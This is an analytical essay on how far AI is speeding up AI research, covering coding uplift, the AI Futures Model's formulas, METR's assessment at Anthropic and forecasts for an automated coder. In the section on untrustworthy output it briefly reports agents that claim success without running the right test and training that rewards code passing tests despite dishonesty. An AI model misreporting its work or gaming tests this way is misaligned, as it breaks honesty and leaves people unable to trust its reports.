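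Naam's figures are less informative about uplift, because an agent that needs one correction during a four-hour task fails by his measure but may still save the researcher three hours. Measures of unaided work are therefore compatible with a coding uplift of 2x or 4x. Such measures are more relevant to an automated coder, which has to work without corrections.

### What would be left for people

Even if the gains do carry over, judgement is the last obstacle only when AI can do the rest of the engineering, and OpenAI's agents do worst at some of that engineering. They succeed at 25% of tasks in writing code to run finished models. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports a 29% success rate in building environments for training and evaluating models. The agents do much better at answering technical questions, with 72%. TechRadar gives 69%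 for communication and 58% for analysis, both above the rate for building research infrastructure.

By these rates, AI is better at analysing results than at writing the code, the reverse of the expected order, but the tasks differ in difficulty. Weak analysis is also harder to spot than broken code, so the rates for analysis and communication may be too high. And some of the engineering requires judgement. Someone who builds a training environment, for example, has to decide what to reward the model for, and a careless choice teaches it the wrong thing. But a lack of research judgement doesn't easily explain the low success rate at writing code to run finished models. That low rate suggests that ordinary engineering could still hold AI back when judgement is no longer the main problem.

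**Review** is already a bottleneck. Anthropic says that people can't review code as fast as the company now produces it. Suppose an engineer used to write code for six hours a day and review colleagues' code for two. If everyone produced eight times as much code and each line still took as long to review, the engineer would have to review code for 16 hours a day.

Anthropic has responded by having Claude read every proposed code change before it goes in. In a test on past changes, Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the claude.ai website. Human engineers had missed those bugs, so Claude adds something to human review. The test didn't measure how many of the bugs that human reviewers catch would get past Claude, which a company would need to know before dismissing those reviewers.

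Vague goals may be becoming less of a problem, if Anthropic's 76% success rate on open-ended work is even roughly right. But an agent can finish a vague task to the user's satisfaction and still miss what the research needed, for example by making an unfair comparison that nobody notices for weeks. Anthropic's measure would probably count that session as a success.

**Untrustworthy output** is harder to separate from coding itself. Some OpenAI researchers told the company that their agents produce "AI slop", low-quality work that people have to check closely before scaling it up. Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project has suggested that "epistemics and alignment" may hold coding back. Epistemics is how well an AI system judges what is true, including whether its own work is sound, and alignment is whether it pursues the goals that people intended. An agent that reports success without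 running the right test is weak in one or the other, and people have to check its work themselves, however well it can program.

If trust is the last obstacle, the automated coder could arrive suddenly, because AI systems might already have the necessary skill and companies would be waiting only for a way to tell good work from bad. It could also arrive much later than coding tests suggest, because training on tests rewards code that passes them, even if the agent has been dishonest about the rest of its work. Coding is expected to be automated first because code can be checked, but the tests don't check for this kind of dishonesty.

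There is nonetheless good evidence that judgement is part of the work that automating coding leaves to people. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked AI models to design new evaluations for its November update, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. OpenAI researchers in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with all the core ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra, and the models helped to carry out those ideas.

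OpenAI also found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of its agents' output between January and August. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because OpenAI measured output in tokens. A decision to stop working on optimisers takes one sentence, while a new training program takes thousands of lines, so planning would be a small share of the agents' output even if they did all of it.

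Infobae reports that pretraining researchers on GPT-6.2 Astra described developing ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights. Another had the main idea alone, but the idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. The change Codex suggested is an example of tactical taste, where one would expect a system trained mainly on code to contribute first.

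## How much faster research goes when only the coding is automated

Suppose AI does all the coding at a company, ten times as fast as before, while people still choose the experiments and interpret the results. Research then speeds up by much less than ten times, because people still need time to think and experiments still need chips. The AI Futures Model has formulas for the research speedup.

### From coding to progress

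In the model, a company's research effort depends on its judgement and on its experiment throughput, which is roughly the number of experiments it gets through in a month:

research effort = judgement × throughput

Doubling the average value of an experiment therefore helps as much as running twice as many. Throughput combines coding labour (*L*) with experiment compute (*K*):

throughput = (*a* × *K*^*ρ* + (1 − *a*) × *L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

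The weight *a* sets how much compute counts relative to coding, and *ρ* (rho) sets how well one can substitute for the other. At *ρ* = 1 they are perfect substitutes. At *ρ* = 0 the formula becomes a Cobb-Douglas function, in which doubling the coding always multiplies throughput by the same factor. Below zero, each doubling helps less than the one before, and compute sets a ceiling on throughput.

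The forecasters' median estimate of *ρ* is −0.155, which implies a limit on how much automating coding alone can speed up research. A company can still speed up a lot before it nears that limit. The corresponding elasticity of substitution is about 0.87, whereas Demirer and colleagues estimated only 0.25 between code and the human work of releasing it.

Both inputs also have diminishing returns. Coders working in parallel get in each other's way, and nobody can debug a program that a colleague hasn't written yet. The model therefore takes the square root of the amount of coding labour. A company with 100 times as many coders gets only ten times as much work from them, the same as if its original coders each worked ten times as fast. The exponent for compute is 0.65, so ten times as many chips count as about 4.5 times as many.

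Research effort makes training more efficient, though each improvement makes the next one harder to find. AI progress also comes from training on more chips, which faster research doesn't provide. If better methods and more training compute each normally account for half of progress, tripling research effort only doubles the overall pace.

### Ten times as much coding

Suppose that coding is half of the work, that *L* rises tenfold, and that compute and judgement stay the same. How much faster the research goes depends on which formula is right:

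| Assumption | Calculation | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing replaces anything else (Amdahl's law) | 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/10) | 1.8x |
| AI Futures Model with equal weights | (0.5 + 0.5 × 10^−0.155)^(−1/0.155) | 2.9x |
| Cobb-Douglas with equal weights | 10^0.5 | 3.2x |

Amdahl's law is a rule from computer engineering for calculating how much faster a whole process gets when one step speeds up. If an experiment takes ten days to code and ten days to run, coding it in one day cuts the total from 20 days to 11. Even instant coding would only halve the total, because the experiment would still take ten days to run.

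This case assumes that chips are available as soon as the code is ready, so it is less pessimistic than it looks. If the company's chips were already busy day and night, finishing the code sooner would only lengthen the queue of experiments, and the research wouldn't speed up at all.

The equal weights are an assumption made for this example. The forecasters chose their settings for throughput by estimating what would happen in extreme cases, such as ten times the compute or unlimited coding labour. They think unlimited coding would make research progress between 2 and 201 times as fast, with 90% confidence. If *ρ* is −0.155, each value in that range implies a weight for compute, and the weight in turn implies a speed-up for the tenfold example:

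| Speed-up from unlimited coding | Implied weight on compute | Speed-up from ten times the coding |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 90% | 1.2x |
| 20x | 63% | 2.1x |
| 87x | 50% | 2.9x |
| 201x | 44% | 3.3x |

The 20x is the middle of the forecasters' range on a multiplicative scale, so a speed-up of about 2x probably represents their view better than the 2.9x that equal weights give.

The forecasters hardly know how much unlimited coding would speed up research, with estimates ranging from 2x to 201x. This matters less for the first automated coder, because the range for ten times the coding is only 1.2x to 3.3x. Getting near the high ceilings would also take vastly more coding. With equal weights, a million times as many coders would increase *L* a thousandfold but speed research up only 13-fold. The table understates the uncertainty because the forecasters are also unsure about *ρ*.

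Their plausible range for *ρ* includes zero, and METR's simpler forecasting model, which Kwa built, uses Cobb-Douglas for labour and compute. When Kwa asked Lifland why the AI Futures Model didn't, Lifland answered, roughly, that Cobb-Douglas implies infinite progress from infinite compute, even if labour never changes. Kwa finds this less absurd than Lifland does, because he thinks a company with infinite compute could build superintelligence within weeks. He also notes that the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10-fold to 100-fold in the period that matters, which limits how far the formulas can diverge. In the example above, a tenfold increase in *L* gives 2.9x, or 3.2x with Cobb-Douglas, and a hundredfold increase gives 6.7x, or 10x with Cobb-Douglas.

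### From lines of code to research

Formulas like these can be applied to Anthropic, where code per engineer rose eightfold. Kwa estimates that this increase raised a researcher's output about 2.8 times. That is the square root of eight, which is the Cobb-Douglas result when coding takes half of a researcher's time.

Eight times as much code doesn't imply a coding uplift of 8x, because researchers may also have changed how much time they spend coding. If coding is a poor substitute for their other work, they will use the time AI saves them to think and write. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, they would spend only 17% of their time coding, and AI would have to make that coding 23 times as fast to produce eight times the code. With an elasticity of 3, they would spend 95% of their time coding and need an uplift of only 4.2x. Their total output rises by a similar factor in both cases,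 2.75 in the first and 3.07 in the second. This stability is partly a coincidence, because the elasticity has almost no effect when code output rises by a factor of about 7.4, which is close to the actual factor of 8.

The same reasoning is evidence against using Amdahl's law to describe researchers' work. If a researcher needed code and thinking in fixed proportions, and thinking went no faster, code output could at most double. Code output rose eightfold, so either extra code has some value without extra thinking, or much of the extra code is worthless.

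Kwa takes the second possibility seriously. He mentions colleagues at METR who used AI to build a diagram of how all the tasks in a project depend on each other, which they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In METR's first trial, developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI (confidence interval 1.2 to 2.6). Kwa divides the eightfold increase by 1.8, assumes that AI helps less with high-stakes code, and gets an increase in researcher output of only 1.8 to 2.1 times.

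He doubts that wordiness explains much of the increase, because Anthropic's code output per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026, when AI was already writing most of the code. His central estimate for researcher output is 2.5 times. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

Kwa converts researchers' output into research speed using a rule from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who suggests that research speed grows roughly as labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute fixed, 2.8 times the output gives Kwa's figure of about 1.8x for the research speed-up. Doubling the speed of research would take 3.5 times the output, which Kwa thinks would require AI to do more than 90% of the coding.

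METR's simpler model gives labour a share of 12% to 35%, which is consistent with Greenblatt's 0.55. METR's share applies to adding people who work in parallel, while Greenblatt's figure applies to making each person faster. The square-root penalty for parallel work turns 0.55 into about 0.28, well within METR's range.

Combining Kwa's formula with Greenblatt's rule gives a rough estimate of how much an automated coder alone would speed up research. The estimate assumes that coding becomes instant and researchers' other work goes no faster. With an elasticity of 0.5, the lowest that Kwa considers plausible, researchers would produce four times as much and research would go about 2.1 times as fast, almost exactly the bottom of the AI Futures Project's range for unlimited coding. If Amdahl's law held instead, researchers would produce twice as much and research would go about 1.5 times as fast.

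These speed-ups leave out the growth of compute, which Kwa says is tripling every year. By Greenblatt's rule, that alone would raise research inputs by a factor of 1.6 a year. A company can therefore make much faster progress than before only partly because of AI, which makes AI's contribution harder to measure from outside.

### METR's investigation inside Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, and METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models,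 records of training compute and headcount, and internal estimates of how fast training methods were improving. It also interviewed about 15 people.

METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is very uncertain, and METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3x or 3x.

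The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5x to 2.8x). Anthropic's safety document for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7x. According to Infobae, METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the current acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of it. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7). In August, their model's forecasts had all put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at 4% or less.

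They stress that speeding up all progress by 1.7x is a much bigger achievement than making employees 1.7 times as productive. By Greenblatt's rule, researchers would have to produce about 2.6 times as much to speed up progress that much. If his rule applies only to better methods, and training compute normally supplies half of the progress, the figure rises to nearly five times. That is still far below the estimates of up to 12x in the staff polls that Infobae reports.

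METR's figure covers more than coding, because Claude also analyses results and discusses ideas, and nobody has published a way to separate these from its coding. On the other hand, Anthropic hasn't automated all its coding yet, and METR heard in interviews that AI mainly assists researchers and makes few fully autonomous contributions. If the doubling is real, a company can reach it well before it has an automated coder.

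The investigation also offers some evidence on whether a shortage of chips cancels out the gains. METR looked for limits on training methods, training compute, experiment compute and data, and saw no evidence that any would seriously hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months. METR isn't confident in this, because its understanding of the limits changed several times as it learned more. The finding is compatible with the AI Futures Model, in which scarce compute reduces the benefit of faster coding but never stops research.

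### Doubts about the estimate

Outsiders can't check most of it, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. This is also the main complaint in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), which contrasts what Anthropic told the public with what METR read. In a public document in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled the pace. In the confidential version that METR read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the indicators in that version.

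KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR said the public document understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the main assessment, METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed low catastrophic risks, but thought they might already have crossed its early-warning threshold for AI-driven research.

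Anthropic hasn't disputed the result. Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own and that AI is speeding up the company's research, though it is hard to say exactly how much. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the following weeks.

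Because of the redactions, readers can judge only the benchmark trend, though this doesn't make the estimate wrong, and METR's staff had no obvious reason to exaggerate. The trend depends on how one analyses it. With other reasonable choices METR got anything from 1.1x to 2.9x, and with models from all developers it got 1.4x. According to Bot Mutiny, METR sees two possible reasons for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent growth look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

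The choice greatly affects the estimate of AI's contribution. If the true acceleration is 1.4x and AI accounts for 80% of it, AI speeds up progress by only about 1.3x. According to Zvi, Greenblatt had expected 1.15x to 1.3x for this year, so this would be at the top of his range. The same calculation gives anything from 1.2x to 2.6x across the range of values that wouldn't surprise METR.

The 80% is open to question, because AI progress has sped up before for other reasons. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found an earlier acceleration on three of four measures and traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Claude Mythos Preview was also a large jump. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes Anthropic, which interviewed the people involved and attributed the gains it could identify to human research done without much help from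 AI.

METR's guess, which concerns the acceleration in October 2026, allows for this. METR thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025, so AI's share must then have grown very quickly. That is possible given how much the models improved over the year, but most of the evidence that would show it is redacted. Even if training compute did not grow faster, Anthropic may have had more chips for experiments, which would speed up research without any help from AI.

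METR also warns that its result may hold only for tasks that a computer or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that AI performance on "messy" tasks might not be improving as fast. Choosing research directions is one of the messiest tasks, so Anthropic's models could be improving twice as fast as before at coding but no faster at judgement.

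The estimate could also be too low. METR says that some growth rates have risen further in recent months, and that the index has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

### Working around the shortage of chips

All these formulas assume that automating coding doesn't change how much compute an experiment needs. But a company with almost unlimited coding labor could try to get each result with less compute. If it succeeded, a shortage of chips would limit its research less.

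A lab with an automated coder could make its training programs faster, so that each test takes less time on the same chips. It could have AI watch every run and stop the hopeless ones on the first day. It could write a small test for each idea, where it once reused a large general one because nobody had time to build a better one. It could also move people to research that needs few chips, such as improving the tools that agents use.

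Each of these acts like extra experiment compute. In the example with equal weights, a tenfold increase in *L* made research 2.9 times as fast. If the company can also learn as much from each experiment using half the compute, research becomes 3.7 times as fast. If each experiment needs only a tenth of the compute, it becomes 6.6 times as fast.

Companies have already begun to change what they work on. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before the announcement of Mythos Preview, estimates that AI made research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic 1.4 times as fast at the start of 2026 and about 1.6 times as fast soon afterwards. It attributes this partly to people moving to work where AI helps most. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thinks measuring how much AI speeds up people's current work is nearly useless, because having AI changes which work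 a company does.

However, switching to work that AI speeds up helps only if that work is worth doing. A team that drops an important but slow experiment for five quick ones of little value raises its uplift but learns less. The diagram that Kwa's colleagues made is a harmless example of the temptation to choose work because AI makes it faster.

Results from small experiments may not hold in a large model, as Anthropic found in its supervision project. Knowing which questions a small experiment can settle takes research judgement.

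An automated coder with poor judgement could therefore achieve only some of these savings. It should be very good at the engineering work of speeding up programs and reducing crashed runs, but designing a test that needs fewer runs requires understanding the question. The engineering savings are also limited, because a program that already uses the chips almost perfectly can't be made twice as fast.

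Kwa thinks AI researchers with superhuman judgement might learn to run experiments with less compute and coordinate well enough to reduce the penalty for working in parallel. The forecasters based their settings on what human researchers would do with unlimited labour or ten times the compute, so the formulas may be too pessimistic about a company run by AI systems.

### From automated coder to superhuman AI researcher

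Once a company has an automated coder, more coding helps less and less, and the pace of research depends increasingly on judgement. In the model, judgement multiplies throughput, so compute doesn't cap the gains from better judgement. If each experiment is worth twice as much, the company makes progress twice as fast on the same chips, leaving aside any gains from more training compute.

The time from the automated coder to the superhuman AI researcher depends on how far AI judgement still has to rise, how much it rises with each tenfold increase in effective compute, and how fast effective compute grows. Suppose the automated coder has the judgement of a median researcher. In the model, the best of 1,000 researchers is 3.1 standard deviations better. Suppose also that each tenfold increase in compute adds one standard deviation, and that effective compute used to grow tenfold every year.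 At that pace, closing the gap would take 3.1 years.

The automated coder shortens this. If it makes research 2.9 times as fast, and training compute still supplies half of the old pace, progress as a whole goes about twice as fast and the gap takes 1.6 years. Here is how the result changes with the starting level and the rate of improvement:

| Starting judgement | Gain per tenfold increase in effective compute | Time to the best researcher's level |
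|---|---|---|
| Median researcher | 1 standard deviation | 1.6 years |
| 25th percentile | 1 standard deviation | 1.9 years |
| Median researcher | 2 standard deviations | 0.8 years |

These inputs are only illustrative, but they show why little depends on the disagreement over whether the first such system will have median judgement or somewhat less. Doubling the rate at which AI judgement improves has a far larger effect. According to Kwa's summary of the AI Futures Project's own tests, the time from the automated coder to superintelligence, a milestone well beyond the superhuman AI researcher, is also very sensitive to this rate.

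The example also leaves out a feedback loop. Better AI judgement makes experiments more valuable, so efficiency improves faster, which leads to models with still better judgement. But each improvement also makes the next one harder to find. Let *m* be the number of times judgement doubles when effective compute doubles once, and *β* the number of times difficulty doubles when efficiency doubles once. If *m* is greater than *β*, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before, even without more chips or coding. If *m* is smaller, progress from judgement alone gradually slows, and further acceleration has to come from more compute.

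*m* is about 0.18 with one standard deviation per tenfold increase, and about 0.37 with two. METR's simpler model assumes that *β* lies between 0.3 and 1, so an *m* of 0.37 could start a runaway process if *β* is near the bottom of that range, but an *m* of 0.18 could not. With Lifland's settings for the AI Futures Model, judgement alone was enough to start a runaway process in 38% of the simulations.

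METR's investigation may have changed the starting point. Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulations in which AI speeds up progress by 1.7x in November 2026. In the typical remaining simulation, AI systems already had a median researcher's judgement in September. An automated coder that arrived later would then start above the median and have less far to go. But they inferred this level of judgement from the speed-up using their model, and nobody has measured it. If coding or cheaper experiments caused more of the speed-up than the model allows, AI judgement could be lower.

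The model also assumes that judgement rises smoothly as effective compute grows. Kokotajlo and Lifland had earlier guessed that there was a 30% chance an AI coder would need a scientific advance to gain what it still lacked. In that case, more effective compute might do little to improve judgement until someone made the advance, and the automated coder could speed up the search for it only as far as the experiments allowed.

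## How the arrival date is estimated

Forecasting the automated coder means estimating how capable an AI system must be to replace the coders and when a company will have a system that capable. The AI Futures Project's August model starts from a score of 161 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and adds 15 points a year. If the required level were 180, the remaining 19 points would take about 15 months, until November 2027. If it were 190, the automated coder would arrive around July 2028. The required level is hard to estimate because nobody has an automated coder to measure.

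Earlier forecasters of advanced AI estimated how much computing it would take to match or train a human brain, and predicted that AI would reach that level once companies could afford that much computing. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report used this approach and gave a median date of 2050 for AI with as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. The AI Futures Project thinks that this approach has a surprisingly good record, but that the performance of actual AI systems is now better evidence.

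The project therefore infers the required level from trends in time horizon, coding uplift and company revenue. Its three forecasters run the model with each trend separately and combine the results, giving uplift the most weight.

### Time horizon

In December 2025 the model used only time horizons. The forecaster chooses a horizon long enough for an AI system to replace the coders and extends METR's trend until it reaches that horizon. The model plots the trend against effective compute rather than calendar time, so the date can change if progress speeds up or slows down.

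Kokotajlo's threshold is a horizon of one working year at 80% success. He lowered it from three years in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April. Suppose the best AI system had an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours in May 2026. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 645 times as long, so reaching it takes about 9.3 doublings. These would take about 37 months at four months each, or about 25 months if the first takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before.

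| Horizon needed | Doublings from 3.1 hours | Date if every doubling takes 4 months | Date if each takes 10% less time than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 working year | 9.3 | June 2029 | June 2028 |
| 3 working years | 10.9 | January 2030 | August 2028 |
| 125 working years | 16.3 | October 2031 | February 2029 |

Lifland's threshold in April was 125 years, the equivalent of 125 engineers spending a year building one large program. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's site, he attributed his disagreement with Kokotajlo partly to how they count such shared work, and partly to his view that an automated coder would have to be more reliable than Kokotajlo thinks. Kokotajlo also argues that AI only needs to handle tasks long enough to start improving quickly, after which its horizon will stay longer than the tasks it faces. Lifland says he doesn't fully understand this argument.

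Lifland's calculations also show that two choices account for almost all of the year and a half between his model's date and Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo's April settings gave June 2028. Changing the current doubling time from 4 months to Lifland's 4.5, which assumes a partial return to the older, slower trend, moved the date to October 2028. Raising the threshold from one year to 125 years then moved it to December 2029, within a month of the date from Lifland's own settings.

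The threshold is the weakest part of the method. In December, Kokotajlo wondered whether a time horizon of one month at 80% success would be enough, or whether it would need to be 100 years. Lifland and colleagues say it isn't clear that any finite horizon would correspond to an automated coder. METR's tasks, however long, leave out some of a coder's work.

The current horizon is also uncertain because it depends on the kind of task. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, the 50% horizon is about 20 times as long on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check as on METR's tasks. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, it is shorter than on METR's by a factor of two or three. If the horizon doubles every four months, a factor of 20 corresponds to about 17 months of progress, and a factor of two or three corresponds to four to six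 months. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses his much larger, 33-fold gap for OpenAI to dispute forecasts that, as early as 2027, AI systems will do tasks that take people years.

Even short extrapolations can go wrong. In January, Cotra (2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*) predicted that the best 50% horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than 40 hours. METR, where she now works, soon estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and by March she thought her forecast was much too conservative. She doesn't take the 12 hours literally, because METR has few very long tasks and often has to guess how long they would take a person.

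Longer tasks are also more expensive to create and to time. Kokotajlo worried in December that METR would have almost given up measuring horizons by 2027, when forecasters would most need to know whether the trend was steepening. He also noted that, because of how METR fits its curve, an AI system that gets better at some tasks and no worse at any others can end up with a shorter horizon.

### Does the horizon trend bend upward?

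With a threshold of 125 years, faster doublings bring the date in the table forward by more than two and a half years. The forecasters expect the doublings to get faster even if AI doesn't speed up research. They reason that AI systems will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, and their horizon will then have no limit. A horizon that doubles at regular intervals never becomes infinite, so the doublings must get faster at some point.

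Lifland and Jurkovic gave another reason in their forecast for *AI 2027*. An engineer who can only do one-hour tasks has to learn planning and record-keeping before taking on a week's work, but someone who can manage a week may need few new skills to manage a year. They suggested going from a week to a year might be about half as hard as going from an hour to a week. Each step is between five and six doublings, so this roughly matches each doubling being 10% easier than the one before.

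A computational physicist who examined the *AI 2027* code objected to the curve itself. If the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take only 40 months in total. In the example above, the horizon would become infinite in September 2029 whether it started at three hours or three nanoseconds. Choosing this curve therefore sets the latest possible arrival date, regardless of how capable today's AI systems are or how high the threshold is.

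The physicist also fitted two curves to METR's data. Both fitted about equally well, but one gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. He doubted that long tasks need few new skills, especially for AI systems that learn from examples, because worked examples of year-long projects are much rarer than those of short tasks.

Lifland and Jurkovic themselves acknowledged a gap in the argument about infinite horizons. METR measures how often an AI system succeeds, not whether it does better than a person. People also fail more often on longer tasks. An AI system could therefore beat people at every task length and still fall below 80% success at some length, which would give it a finite horizon.

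The current model allows for steady doublings as well as faster ones, but the choice still strongly affects the estimated date. With Kokotajlo's December 2025 settings, steady doublings put the automated coder in 2034, five years later than his main result. Steady doublings at the more recent rate of about one every four months gave 2030.

The trend has been steeper since 2024, which could be the start of the predicted bend. In the AI Futures Project's December post, Kokotajlo thought it probably wasn't, because scores on other benchmarks had also started rising faster, and nobody expected those to bend upward. He thought a better explanation was that companies had rapidly increased the compute they spent on reinforcement learning. They can't keep increasing it at the same rate once it takes up most of their training compute. But he still thought it possible that the horizon was about to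 rise sharply.

A one-time change to a steeper line would look much like the start of a bend. To tell them apart, METR would have to measure several more doublings precisely, but its tasks are already too short for that.

### Coding uplift

In December 2025, Kokotajlo wanted to extrapolate coding uplift instead but lacked the data. By August 2026, he and his colleagues thought they had enough to try. Their simplest extrapolation assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. An uplift of 1x means AI gives no help, so subtracting 1 leaves only the speedup from AI.

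Kokotajlo's estimates were an uplift of 2x in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and 20x for an automated coder. The excess over 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The result is May 2028. Here is how the date changes with the inputs:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time of (uplift − 1) | Uplift needed | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | May 2028 |
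| 4x | 3.5 months | 20x | May 2027 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 20x | May 2029 |
| 2x | 8 months | 20x | June 2029 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | September 2028 |

The choice of threshold matters little in the uplift method, since raising it from 20x to 32x adds less than four months to the estimate. In the time-horizon method, plausible thresholds differ by a factor of 125. Lifland and colleagues prefer uplift mainly because of this difference. They also expect uplift to grow closer to exponentially than time horizon does, which leaves less room for dispute about the shape of the curve.

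The weak point is the doubling time, which Kokotajlo based mainly on two surveys at Anthropic. In September 2025, a group of the company's heaviest Claude Code users reported a median uplift of 1.25x with Claude Sonnet 4.5. About seven months later, employees reported an average of 4x with Mythos Preview. The uplift above 1x had therefore grown from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. But Mythos Preview was above the usual capability trend, and correcting for this lengthens the doubling time to 3.5 months. Kokotajlo settled on five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought uplift was growing more slowly.

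Kokotajlo argues that employees who overestimate their uplift won't distort the doubling time unless they exaggerate more than before. This is true if they always inflate the excess over 1x by the same factor. But the excess in the earlier survey was so small that a small error there would change the doubling time a lot. If the true uplift in September 2025 had been 1.5x, the corrected doubling time would be almost five months instead of 3.5. The surveys also covered different groups, and a trend through two points can't show whether growth is exponential.

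The 12x figure from Anthropic's staff polls would imply a much earlier date. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this was double the figure staff gave a few months earlier with Mythos 5. If 12x were the coding uplift in October 2026, uplift would reach 20x by about February 2027 at Kokotajlo's doubling time. But the polls were weak evidence, and they covered all of the employees' work, not just coding.

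In the full model, the forecasters enter the current uplift and how fast it is growing, and the model calculates the capability level at which AI can do all the coding. It assumes the share of coding tasks AI can do follows an S-shaped curve as capability rises. By default, the curve would level off at 105%, so it passes 100% at a definite capability level. If it levelled off at exactly 100%, some important tasks would always remain for people, and the automated coder would never arrive. The forecasters think that outcome is unrealistic, though Kwa calls the 105% figure somewhat arbitrary.

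### Revenue

The third trend is the annualised revenue of the leading AI developer, which has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecasters extend this relationship, guess how much revenue a company would have when it first built an automated coder, and find the index score that matches that revenue.

Suppose the leading company earns $50 billion a year and the threshold is $1 trillion. Revenue has to grow 20-fold, which corresponds to about 19.5 points, or 16 months at 15 points a year. The automated coder would arrive around December 2027. A threshold of $10 trillion would delay its arrival by a year.

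Anthropic's revenue has grown tenfold a year for several years, but the forecasters don't expect that to continue. Their median estimates of its current growth are between fivefold and sevenfold a year. At fivefold growth, the two thresholds in the example give arrival dates of about June 2028 and the end of 2029.

Revenue is easier to measure than uplift but much less closely connected to coding. It can rise because a company raises its prices or uses more of its chips to serve customers. A company could also build an automated coder for its own use before earning anything from it. The revenue threshold is the weakest assumption, since no one can tell from a company's accounts how much it should be earning when it no longer needs its coders.

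In December, Kokotajlo had considered a cruder version, which extended revenue until it made up most of the world economy. From $20 billion, growing 4.1-fold a year, revenue would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. He trusted this less than the full model but gave it some weight. The AI Futures Project noted at the time that every earlier fast-growing technology sector had eventually levelled off.

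### How independent are the three methods?

With Kokotajlo's settings, all three methods gave nearly the same date. This struck him because he had guessed the inputs without first working out the results, and it made him somewhat more confident in the forecast. His colleagues also found the agreement encouraging.

The methods have different sources of error. Employees who overrate themselves in a survey don't affect the company's revenue, and a flaw in METR's tasks doesn't affect the survey. A badly misleading measure would therefore probably have given a different date from the others.

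But all three methods use the same forecast of how fast AI capability will rise, and they use separate evidence only for the level the automated coder requires. Their agreement therefore isn't evidence that the forecast is right. Suppose all three put the automated coder at 180 on the Epoch index. If the index rises by 10 points a year instead of 15, all three arrival dates move from November 2027 to July 2028.

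The forecasters also had a lot of freedom in choosing that level. A tenfold change in the revenue threshold moves the date by a year or more, and the difference between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's horizon thresholds moves it by 14 months. Someone who already expected an automated coder around 2028 could easily choose thresholds that gave that date without intending to. Lifland and colleagues say in a footnote that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs, except that Lifland saw the simple uplift model's results before choosing his uplift values.

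Kokotajlo's fourth method compares the speed of actual progress with the speed in *AI 2027*, which put its superhuman coder in early 2027. If progress since April 2025 has been 75% as fast as in the scenario, the milestone would come in mid-2027. At 60%, it would come in early 2028. He saw this as further agreement with the other estimates, but the speed is an average over several measures, including revenue and uplift, so this method partly reuses the same evidence as the others.

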